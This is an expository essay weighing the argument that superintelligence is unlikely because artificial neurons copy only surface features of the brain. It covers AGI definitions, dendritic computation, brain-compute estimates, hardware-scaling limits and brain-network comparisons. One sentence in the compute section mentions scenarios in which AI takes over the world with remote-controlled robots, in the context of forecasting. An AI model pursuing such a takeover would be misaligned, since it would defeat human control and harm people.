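# The case that superintelligence is very unlikely, and the claim that AI copies only the surface of the brain

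## What is claimed, and the steps from the brain to the forecast

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that would greatly outperform the best humans at virtually all tasks that require thought. Some scientists and philosophers hold that such a machine will very probably never exist, and many of them base this view on a comparison between AI and the brain. Today's AI systems run on artificial neural networks, which take their name and general structure from nervous tissue. These skeptics argue that the networks copy only that general structure, and that human intelligence depends on parts of the brain that engineers left out.

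### Superintelligence and AGI

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skill, wisdom and scientific creativity. He left open what it is made of and whether it has experiences. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no single person could, they are worse than one brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page critical of the whole idea, quotes a looser definition from Bostrom's later book, which describes intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". Outperforming humans in "many" domains is easier than doing so in "practically every" field,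 so an argument that machines won't meet the first definition may not rule out their meeting the second.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means something more modest than superintelligence, a machine with about the same breadth of ability as a capable human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides this into ten abilities taken from human intelligence testing, such as reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage, and gives each a tenth of the score. The standard is one person's abilities, and the paper expressly excludes the combined skills of all educated people.

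Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, uses "AGI" to mean a "hypothetical superintelligent agent" that does any intellectual task a human can do, faster and better. When he concludes that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, he is therefore denying superintelligence. If he used the term as Hendrycks and colleagues do, he would be denying even a machine on a par with one educated adult, which is a much bolder claim.

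Other definitions vary more widely. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by two questions: whether a system must already do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and whether the tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter measure intelligence over all computable environments, a standard no human comes near. Even "human-level" is hard to define because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks for comparing them with a machine.

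### The artificial neuron and the living one

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant (the "bias") and f the activation function. A common choice of f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2, 1 and 4, weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of −0.5, the neuron computes:

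y = f(0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 − 0.5) = f(0.5) = 0.5

If the third input drops to zero, the sum falls to −0.5 and the output is 0. A neural network consists of many such units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer receives text, images or the state of a game as numbers, and the last layer outputs the answer.

Training sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. It starts from arbitrary values, compares the network's output with the desired one, and measures the gap with an error function. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats. Suppose the neuron above should have produced 1. Its squared error is (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to each weight is 2 × (0.5 − 1) times the matching input, which gives −2, −1 and −4. The slope for the bias is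 −1. Subtracting one hundredth of each slope changes the weights to 0.52, −0.99 and 0.29 and the bias to −0.49. The output rises to 0.72 and the error falls to about 0.08. In a network of many layers, backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate the slope for every weight. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that "grown" or "found" describes such weights better than "crafted".

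The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which are living cells joined by about 100 trillion connections. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* outlines how they work. Neighbouring cells release molecules called neurotransmitters into the gaps between cells, and a neuron receives them on branching arms called dendrites. Some of these molecules make the neuron more likely to fire, and others make it less likely. When it fires, a burst of electricity runs down a long fibre, the axon, whose endings release molecules towards the next cells. The rate of firing also carries information. For example, one neuron in a maggot, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, fires faster the further the body stretches. Slower substances called neuromodulators spread across whole regions of the brain and help it adapt to a new situation within seconds or minutes.

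### From 1943 to language models

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts linked the two kinds of neuron in 1943 by treating each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. They showed that a network of such devices can do simple calculations with true and false statements. In the notation above, suppose a unit has two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, and fires whenever its sum is positive. It computes "and", because it fires only if both inputs are 1. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways in the brain grow stronger with use. In 1958 the US Navy unveiled Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that used this general kind of learning. It read punched cards, predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right, and adjusted its weights depending on whether it was correct.

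Later AI research borrowed from biology less consistently. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system of cats passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex shapes, and the networks that recognise objects in images are based on a simplified version of that finding. Backpropagation, which Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularised in a 1986 paper, did not come directly from neuroscience. In 1998 Bostrom, though an optimist about machine intelligence, wrote that backpropagation scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. Faster parallel computation changed that, and networks grew from three layers in the 1990s to hundreds in the 2010s. Today's large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes them as systems trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word,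 from the text before it. Developers usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument from the brain runs like this:

1. AI copies only surface features of the brain.
2. Human general intelligence depends on the features left out.
3. Machines will not acquire those features.
4. No other route leads to superhuman ability at all tasks.

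So superintelligence is very unlikely.

Neuroscientists and historians of science often state the first premise bluntly. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch and Pitts framework is "complete rubbish", and Tomaso Poggio of MIT calls artificial neurons "caricatures of biological neurons". The second premise is that the differences matter for intelligence, and listing them does not show this by itself. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, comes close to this premise when he says that artificial networks have "no way to reason" like a human brain and that biological detail would help a great deal. In 1998, Bostrom bet on the opposite, that one could replace the brain's neurons with "simple standardized elements" and keep the intelligence.

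Ramaswamy is also trying to add some of the missing biology to artificial networks, so a sceptic who agrees with him so far still needs a reason to think such efforts will fail, which the third premise is meant to supply. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) attributes part of the problem to architectures that cannot restructure themselves, and concludes that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. *What General Intelligence Requires* is more cautious. It grants that larger models do better on tests, but denies that higher scores show that they meet the requirements of general intelligence, because the available tests do not cover all of those requirements. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go furthest, arguing that no mathematical model can capture a system as complex as a mind.

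The conclusion does not follow without the fourth premise. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that AI research is "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. If he is right, the first three premises could all be true of a machine that still surpasses people.

A chain of four premises also needs more confidence in each link than one might expect. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the ones before it are true, gives all four together about 41%. For the argument alone to support 95% confidence that superintelligence will never come, each link has to average nearly 99%. (A sceptic may of course have separate reasons for the same conclusion, and then the total can be higher.)

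### Five conclusions of different strength

How much the argument proves depends on how strongly one reads "will not" and "no other route". Sceptics draw at least five conclusions, and their critics often answer one with evidence about another.

The strongest claim is that superintelligence is impossible. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) attribute a version of this claim to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, in which intelligence arises only from biological evolution, so a non-biological machine cannot have it. This version rules out a superintelligent machine at any date and on any budget, but not a superintelligence made by modifying living brains, a possibility Bostrom has raised.

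A second group accepts that a solution may exist in principle but argues that finding it is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow too fast with the size of the problem for any real computer. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues make this argument about learning human-like AI from data. Goldfeder and colleagues also call generality "intractable", but they use the word loosely, for the loss from spreading limited resources over ever more tasks.

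Sublime concludes that present methods will not get there. Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, has likewise said, "The technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there." The New York Times article that quotes him, excerpted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, allows that the missing idea "could arrive tomorrow", though the industry would then need years to develop it. One can therefore be confident that current neural networks are insufficient and still be unsure about what will follow them.

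Another claim is that superintelligence is far off, which can't be tested unless it comes with a date. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman, who expects "massive superhuman intelligence" to require changes in the social, physical and intellectual fabric of society, and "changes like that take time". Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* argued against early arrival when the debate was about GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gato.

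Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that no machine will excel at every task. They hold that humans are specialists too. By their account, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a modern program. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method works best on every problem, and infer that specialised systems will beat general ones. Yet they propose that the field aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do". That goal is unlikely to reassure a reader worried about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

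Some sceptics decline to forecast at all. Fisher and Severini describe the philosopher Margaret Boden as doubting that long-range predictions about technology have much value. Her doubt applies equally to a confident date for superintelligence and to a confident claim that it will never arrive.

### Why estimates of catastrophic risk depend on it

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a statement warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited such warnings when he called for global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that people responded to the warnings without first asking whether AI is heading for anything so transformative.

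In a simple estimate, the chance of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence is the chance that superintelligence arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. If the second figure is 10%, chosen only for illustration, a reader who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving this century would put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. A reader who gives it a 1% chance would put it at 0.1%. Their estimates differ fifty-fold even though they agree about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

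The five conclusions affect that calculation differently. Impossibility sets the first factor to zero, and intractability brings it close to zero for as long as the obstacle stands. "Not by present methods" lowers it only to the extent that new methods seem unlikely, and "not soon" mostly postpones the danger. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to "not soon" that working out how to make such machines safe may take even longer than building them. If machines fall short only at some tasks, much depends on which ones, because a system that writes poor poetry could still be superhuman at breaking into computers. Sublime places the danger in the limitations, uses and poor regulation of existing systems, which an estimate that counts only superintelligence leaves out.

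## What the artificial neuron leaves out, and how much computing the brain does

A living neuron does far more than an artificial one, which computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed function to it. Sceptics draw two different conclusions from this. Some infer that networks of such simple units lack something intelligence needs. Others grant that a computer could do the brain's work in principle, but think each cell does so much computing that no machine will match the brain. The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) argues the second in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*. He writes that chips will soon hold as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but that what happens inside a neuron is "vastly more complex than one transistor or logical gate", and neuroscientists keep discovering more of it. He expects that by the time engineers build electronic neurons that match today's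 understanding of living ones, that understanding will have changed.

A list of details missing from the artificial neuron proves little by itself, because some of a real cell's machinery may serve only to feed and repair the cell. A missing detail matters here only if thinking gets worse without it.

### Spikes, synapses, chemicals and glial cells

Living neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and both the number of spikes and their timing can carry information. An artificial neuron outputs a single number, roughly equivalent to a firing rate. Stone (2024), in *AI versus the human brain*, adds that this number depends only on the present inputs, whereas a living cell's voltage also depends on what reached it shortly before. Timing matters for some abilities. People can tell where a sound comes from when it reaches one ear about ten millionths of a second before the other, and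 cells in the brainstem do this by comparing arrival times. No one has shown that timing matters in a comparable way for reasoning or planning, and neuroscientists still argue over how far the cortex relies on exact timing. Engineers supply memory of recent inputs at the level of the network. A language model draws on all the text in its context window at every step.

There is a much stronger case that learning depends on changes in synapses, the junctions between neurons. In one well-studied process, the neurotransmitter glutamate opens a gate called the NMDA receptor, calcium flows in, and a chain of proteins installs more receptors of another kind, which strengthens the connection. Rats learn mazes badly when experimenters block the NMDA receptor with drugs. Artificial networks have a counterpart, since training changes their weights, but developers usually freeze the weights before release.

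Neuromodulators, the brain's slower chemical signals, affect behaviour. Quanta Magazine reports studies in which molecules released from different branches of the same tree of nerve endings influenced whether a mouse ran or stopped. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, says of this complexity that "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". Srikanth Ramaswamy's group at Newcastle is trying to add it to artificial networks. In preliminary work from 2024, they programmed artificial neurons to fire at different rates, and the networks learned better. The group later proposed that signals modelled on neuromodulators would help a network go on learning, but this is still a theory. If the approach works, it will show both that the missing chemistry is useful and that engineers can supply it in software.

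Neurons also switch genes on and off as they work, and long-term memories depend on the new proteins that result. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers emphasized this in *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, a 2015 blog post, writing that neurons change their genome daily to suit the task. Readers objected that the daily changes affect which genes are active, not the DNA code itself. Either way, the process is slow. A process that updates once a minute needs 12,000 times fewer updates than one that updates every five milliseconds, so gene regulation may be essential to memory and still add little to the amount of computing the brain does.

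Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons. They clear away used neurotransmitters, supply nutrients and insulate axons, and biologists long regarded them as merely supporting neurons. Dettmers lists them among the contributors to the brain's computing and mentions that Einstein had unusually many, but one brain is very weak evidence. Han and colleagues (2013) provide stronger evidence. They grafted precursors of human glial cells into newborn mice, and as adults these mice learned faster than normal mice in several tests, including a maze. Mice that received grafts of mouse glia did not improve. The experiment shows that glia matter for learning in mice, but not whether they compute anything themselves or just keep the synapses in better condition.

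### What one dendrite can compute

Dendrites produce spikes of their own, although neuroscientists once thought they only carried a neuron's inputs to the cell body to be added up. NMDA receptors contribute to these spikes because they open fully only if neurotransmitter arrives while the branch is already electrically excited. Several inputs close together on one branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell.

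Gidon and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic Action Potentials and Computation in Human Layer 2/3 Cortical Neurons*, looked for such spikes in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. They placed fine electrodes on the cell bodies and dendrites. Some dendrites produced an unusual calcium spike, which was largest when the injected current only just passed the threshold and shrank as the current grew. When the researchers built this behaviour into a computer model of the cell, a single branch responded to either of two inputs but not to both at once.

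Logicians call this function exclusive-or, and it has a special place in the history of neural networks because no single artificial neuron can compute it. Suppose a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero. Exclusive-or then requires four things:

- with no input it stays silent, so b ≤ 0;
- with the first input alone it fires, so w₁ + b > 0;
- with the second alone it fires, so w₂ + b > 0;
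- with both it stays silent, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b is greater than −b. Since −b is zero or more, the fourth condition fails. So one dendrite in the model can do something that a whole artificial neuron can't.

Two artificial neurons and a subtraction can compute exclusive-or, though. If f returns its input when positive and zero otherwise, then f(x₁ + x₂) − 2f(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 for either input alone and 0 for both or neither. The finding therefore raises the number of artificial neurons needed to match a living one, but gives no reason to think that a large enough number would fail. The exclusive-or result also comes from the model, and nobody has shown that people use it when they think.

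In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London estimated how large an artificial network must be to match a single neuron. They used a simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex, built from differential equations that describe the electrical activity in each part of the cell, as Neuroscience News' *Single Neurons Might Behave as Networks* explains. They gave the simulated cell synaptic inputs, recorded when it fired to the millisecond, and trained artificial networks to predict the output from the inputs. A good match took a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, one hidden layer was enough.

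Most of the depth, then, came from a single type of receptor. A sceptic can fairly say that an artificial neuron leaves out processing equivalent to that of a small deep network. But the number of layers also depends on the kind of network used to model the neuron. A standard deep network may need more layers because it has to build memory and interaction between inputs from parts that have neither.

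Later work supports this. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2024) gave a single artificial unit its own slowly fading memory. It matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand trainable parameters, while the original network had used millions. In *What Makes Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons Functionally Complex*, Aizenbud and colleagues (2024) scored the complexity of neurons by how hard they are for a deep network to imitate. Human neurons scored markedly higher than rat neurons, mostly because of their larger, more branched dendrites and their NMDA receptors. This difference may help explain why people are cleverer than rats, but human brains also differ from rat brains in many other ways, including size.

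### Two estimates a million times apart

The complexity of a single neuron matters to the forecast mainly because it affects how much computing the whole brain does. Researchers usually measure computing in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. They give a computer's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a computation in total FLOP.

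The most thorough attempt is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how fast a computer with the right software would have to be to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, and approached the question in four ways.

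His preferred method counts the events in the brain that seem to matter. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives a spike every one to ten seconds. If processing each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Another method starts with the computing a machine needs to roughly do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. An image-recognition network of the 2010s needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture. If we suppose, for illustration, that classifying ten pictures a second is the work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10¹³ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. Dettmers had made the same complaint more sharply in 2015, arguing that labeling photographs is only a small part of what vision does for a person, who can look at an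 unfamiliar plant and judge its age and how much water it needs without knowing its name.

Physics limits how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith only sketches his remaining method, which starts from how much information the brain can pass between its parts each second.

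He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match what the brain can do, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He acknowledges that he isn't a neuroscientist, that the field has no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

Dettmers's 2015 figure is 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about a million times Carlsmith's central one, and he calls it a lower bound. He was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had expected computers to match the brain's power around 2020. Kurzweil, he objected, had treated neurons as simple switches, whereas each one resembles an entire small image-recognition network. His total is a product:

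86 billion neurons × 200 time steps a second × 10,000 synapses × 5 × (50 × 5) × 5 = 1.075 × 10²¹

The 50 × 5 stands for fifty dendrites with five branches each. The other fives stand for the five most recent time steps, counted once for the synapses and again for the branches to account for lingering effects.

Without those last four numbers the product is 1.7 × 10¹⁷, close to the top of Carlsmith's range. So most of the extra comes from a factor of 6,250 for what happens in the dendrites, and that factor is hard to defend. Multiplying synapses by branches means doing a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, yet each synapse sits on one branch and affects the others only through the combined signal it helps to produce. One could process the 10,000 synapses, then the 250 branches, and add the two. Lingering effects don't need a fivefold recalculation either, because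 a program can store the cell's current state and update it. With those two changes the total falls back to about 1.8 × 10¹⁷. There is also a slip in the inputs. The post gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, while 10,000 for each of 86 billion neurons makes 860 trillion. (Stone's count is about 600 trillion, so here the larger number is nearer the mark.)

Dettmers could reply that his model omits a great deal, including glia, gene regulation and everything involved in learning. Including some of that would raise the estimate again. The small artificial units of Spieler and colleagues allow a rough check. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons requires ten thousand parameters, and each parameter requires two operations every millisecond, the total is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is well above Carlsmith's range but about 600 times lower than Dettmers's estimate.

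The energy ceiling is awkward for the higher figure too. At 10²¹ operations a second, the brain's 20 watts would leave each operation with enough energy to erase about six bits, so the brain would be working almost at the physical limit while also using energy to keep its cells alive. The figure could still fit under the ceiling if it counts the operations needed to simulate the brain's physics, because simulating a physical process, such as a splash of water, can take far more arithmetic than the process itself performs. But then doing the brain's job may take far fewer than 10²¹ operations a second.

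The deeper disagreement is that Dettmers asks how much processing goes on in the brain, while Carlsmith asks how much is enough to perform the same tasks. Dettmers thinks the two amounts are nearly the same. He argues that brains use so much energy that evolution must have removed the waste, and that it is "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms from people who don't yet understand how the brain learns. His argument is reasonable for tasks evolution selected for, such as walking and reading faces, but much weaker for long division, which a pocket calculator does better than anyone on a tiny fraction of the brain's power. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it includes both kinds of task.

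### A human upbringing in FLOP

A brain's speed doesn't measure the total computing needed to produce a capable mind, because training a network takes far more computing than running it once. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computing to train as to label one picture. For a person, the nearest equivalent of training is growing up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age thirty, and a brain running at 10²¹ performs about 10³⁰.

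For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, put the largest training run of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | FLOP per second | FLOP in thirty years | The 2025 training run by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times larger |
| Carlsmith, central | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times larger |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times larger |
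| Every neuron copied with a small unit | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 times smaller |
| Dettmers | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times smaller |

The verdict depends almost entirely on which row is used. If Carlsmith's range is right, developers already have more computing than a human upbringing takes, and whatever still separates their systems from a person must lie in the software, the data or some resource other than FLOP. That would be a problem both for anyone who expected computing power alone to deliver human-level machines and for sceptics who say the computing will never be available.

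On Dettmers's figure, the shortfall in computing is a factor of 2,000, or about eleven doublings. If the computing used in the largest training runs doubled every six months, closing the gap would take five and a half years. At his cautious rate for hardware, one doubling every three years, it would take 33 years. Neither estimate is a reason to rule out closing the gap this century.

He based his more pessimistic conclusion instead on the speed of the fastest supercomputer of the time, China's Tianhe-2, which managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on a test that resembles practical work. That speed would have to double 21 times to reach his figure for the brain. Using three different growth rates, he estimated that this would happen in 2037, 2053 or 2078, and he thought 2078 the most realistic. He added that a date after 2100 "might be not too far off", because his figure was a lower bound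 and neural networks are harder to spread over many machines than ordinary programs. He therefore called a singularity (runaway technological growth set off by superhuman AI) unlikely this century.

AI hardware has since grown faster than he allowed for. His earliest date implies a doubling about every year, which would have brought the fastest machine to roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second by 2025. By then companies were assembling clusters of 100,000 chips, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Even if the chips did useful work only a fifth of the time, such a cluster reached 2 × 10¹⁹, more than thirty times his fastest schedule. This comparison somewhat overstates the clusters' advantage, because AI chips work with less precise numbers than the supercomputer test requires, and because much of the growth came from spending more money. Still, he had predicted that neural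 networks would do worse than the test suggested, but they did much better.

The number of artificial minds one could run also depends on how much computing the brain does. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that some scenarios in which AI takes over the world with remote-controlled robots would not work if each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one such chip running at full capacity could do the same amount of computing, but at 10²¹ it would take a million. Using a million chips to match one scientist would be a remarkable achievement but not worth the cost, and nobody could make many copies of such a machine.

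### Twenty watts against a data centre

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and sceptics often cite this as a sign that engineers are taking the wrong approach. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 drew 24 million watts, as much as 1.2 million brains. A cluster of 100,000 modern chips, each drawing about a kilowatt including cooling, uses about 100 million watts, as much as five million brains. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that there is "no way" a neural network could run on the power a brain uses.

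Comparing a data centre's power use with a brain's leaves out a lot. A data centre answers many people at once, so its total has to be divided among them first. A brain also needs a body, which uses about 100 watts, and growing and cooking the body's food takes more energy. It is also unclear how to count training. A brain running at 20 watts uses only about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in thirty years. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that achieve 20 to 40% of their top speed, uses roughly 350 to 700 million kilowatt-hours, as much as about 70,000 to 130,000 brains use in those thirty years. But anyone can copy the resulting weights, while an upbringing produces only one adult. In Quanta Magazine's article, Leo Kozachkov of IBM Research points out that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to prepare the brain to learn, and it isn't clear whether that should count towards the brain's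 total.

The gap in energy use may not matter much economically. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, its author estimates that if we understood the rest of how the brain works, about 1,000 chips could run 1,000 brain-sized models at a kilowatt each. A kilowatt is about a hundred times what a brain uses but only about ten times what a whole person uses, and it costs ten cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. However, the estimate assumes a low figure for the brain's computing. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, one mind would need a million chips, which would draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

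Inefficiency is a weakness of present machines and perhaps a sign that better designs exist. But an inefficient machine may still outperform a person, just as a crane uses far more energy than dock workers but can lift heavier loads.

### Dettmers's later argument from the limits of hardware

The argument in Dettmers's *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) is about chips and hardly concerns the brain. By then he was at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI and was known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware, so he was writing about his own field.

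He starts from the premise that computing is a physical process. A chip has to bring data together before it can do arithmetic on them, and the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient, but moving data to and from memory improves much less. Memory already takes up nearly all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily add more arithmetic units, he says, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

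He adds that, as a general rule, steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. For years, AI could make steady gains on a steady budget because graphics chips, the processors on which most AI runs, improved exponentially. He thinks that has ended. By his account, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and the gains since then came from one-time improvements, such as faster memory and rounding numbers to 16 bits, then 8, then 4, which leaves little room for further rounding. He says that better ways of wiring chips together will run out in 2026 or 2027, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum. He concludes that scaling has one or perhaps two more years before it becomes physically infeasible.

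Dettmers takes superintelligence to be the idea that a machine as good as a human could improve itself without limit. He calls this a fantasy, arguing that the machine would face the same diminishing returns as everyone else. He defines AGI as AI that can do everything humans do, including physical work, for which he thinks training data are too expensive to collect. He does consider AI useful. In another post a month later, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

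Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, replied within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) sets out his main points. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. Better software could put much of the unused capacity to work. The models of late 2025 were also trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show the effects of the newest chips and the largest clusters. Fu and Dettmers debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the resources needed to move data and Fu emphasized the performance that present systems waste.

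Fu's reply is a stronger objection to Dettmers's two-year deadline, which falls at the end of 2027, than to the principle behind it. Raising use of the chips from 20% to 100% would multiply training power by five, a little over two doublings, and no real system reaches 100%. Some of the idle time also comes from the problem Dettmers describes, arithmetic units waiting for data. Fu expects further gains from 4-bit training, but Dettmers has already counted that as the last of the one-off features. However, building larger clusters takes only more chips and the money to buy them, not better chips.

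Even if Dettmers is right about all of it and hardware stops improving, this rules out human-level AI only if such AI needs more computing power than the hardware limit allows. The main support he has offered for so high a requirement is the 2015 calculation with its factor of 6,250. If Carlsmith's central estimate holds, the machines of 2025 already had enough computing power, and the outcome would depend on better algorithms and data. Dettmers himself expects software to matter more from now on, and he points to small companies that have come close to the leading models with far fewer resources.

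Dettmers's argument from diminishing returns is evidence against runaway growth, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention runaway growth, and a machine could meet it slowly and at great expense. Dettmers also holds that human intelligence has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply the energy for a fetus with a larger brain, and that digital computers are close to the same kind of limit. But the limit set by what a mother can eat has no obvious connection with the limit set by a chip's memory and wiring, and he doesn't show that computers will reach their limit before they surpass human intelligence.

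## Whether trained networks resemble brains in more than outline

The claim that AI copies only surface features of the brain can apply to a network's overall design or to how the network works after training. Engineers choose the design, so one can compare it with the brain using descriptions of each. Training then sets the weights, so the finished network may work like a brain in ways that nobody copied. To find out, researchers have to look inside both trained networks and brains.

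AI research borrowed less from biology after its early years. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, calls transformers "un-brain-like" because they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time. In The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, describes how neuroscience and AI diverged and where they might still meet. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, calls the two fields "only loosely interconnected", but a citation analysis in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) found a real and growing connection between them.

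A network trained to recognise objects or predict words may arrive at some of the brain's solutions even if its designers didn't copy them, because the problem is similar. Birds and bats likewise evolved wings separately.

### Scoring a network against a brain

Most comparisons follow the same steps:

1. Record brain activity while people or animals look at pictures, read or listen.
2. Give the network the same pictures or words and record the activity of its artificial neurons.
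3. Fit a linear map, a weighted sum of the network's activities that comes as close as possible to the brain's response.
4. Use the map to predict the brain's responses to pictures or words left out of the fitting, and score the predictions.

The recordings often come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, the map has the form:

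predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + ... + wₙaₙ + b

Here the a's are the network's activities and the w's are new weights, which the researchers fit to the brain data without changing the network. There can be more of these weights than data points. One layer of the language model GPT2-XL has 1,600 activities, while one widely used experiment has only 384 sentences. A formula this flexible could fit the data by chance, so researchers penalise large weights and test the formula on new data.

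Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, score the predictions with this formula:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the map) / (mean squared error of always guessing the training average)

Suppose a voxel's responses to four new sentences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the training average is 2.5. Guessing 2.5 each time gives a mean squared error of 1.25. If the map predicts 1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 3.5, its error is 0.25, and R² is 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8. A map that predicts no better than the average scores zero or less.

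Many studies then adjust for noise, since no model can predict random variation. If only 10% of a voxel's variation is predictable in principle and the map captures all of it, the adjusted score is 100% of "explainable variance", even though the model fails to predict 90% of the variation the scanner recorded.

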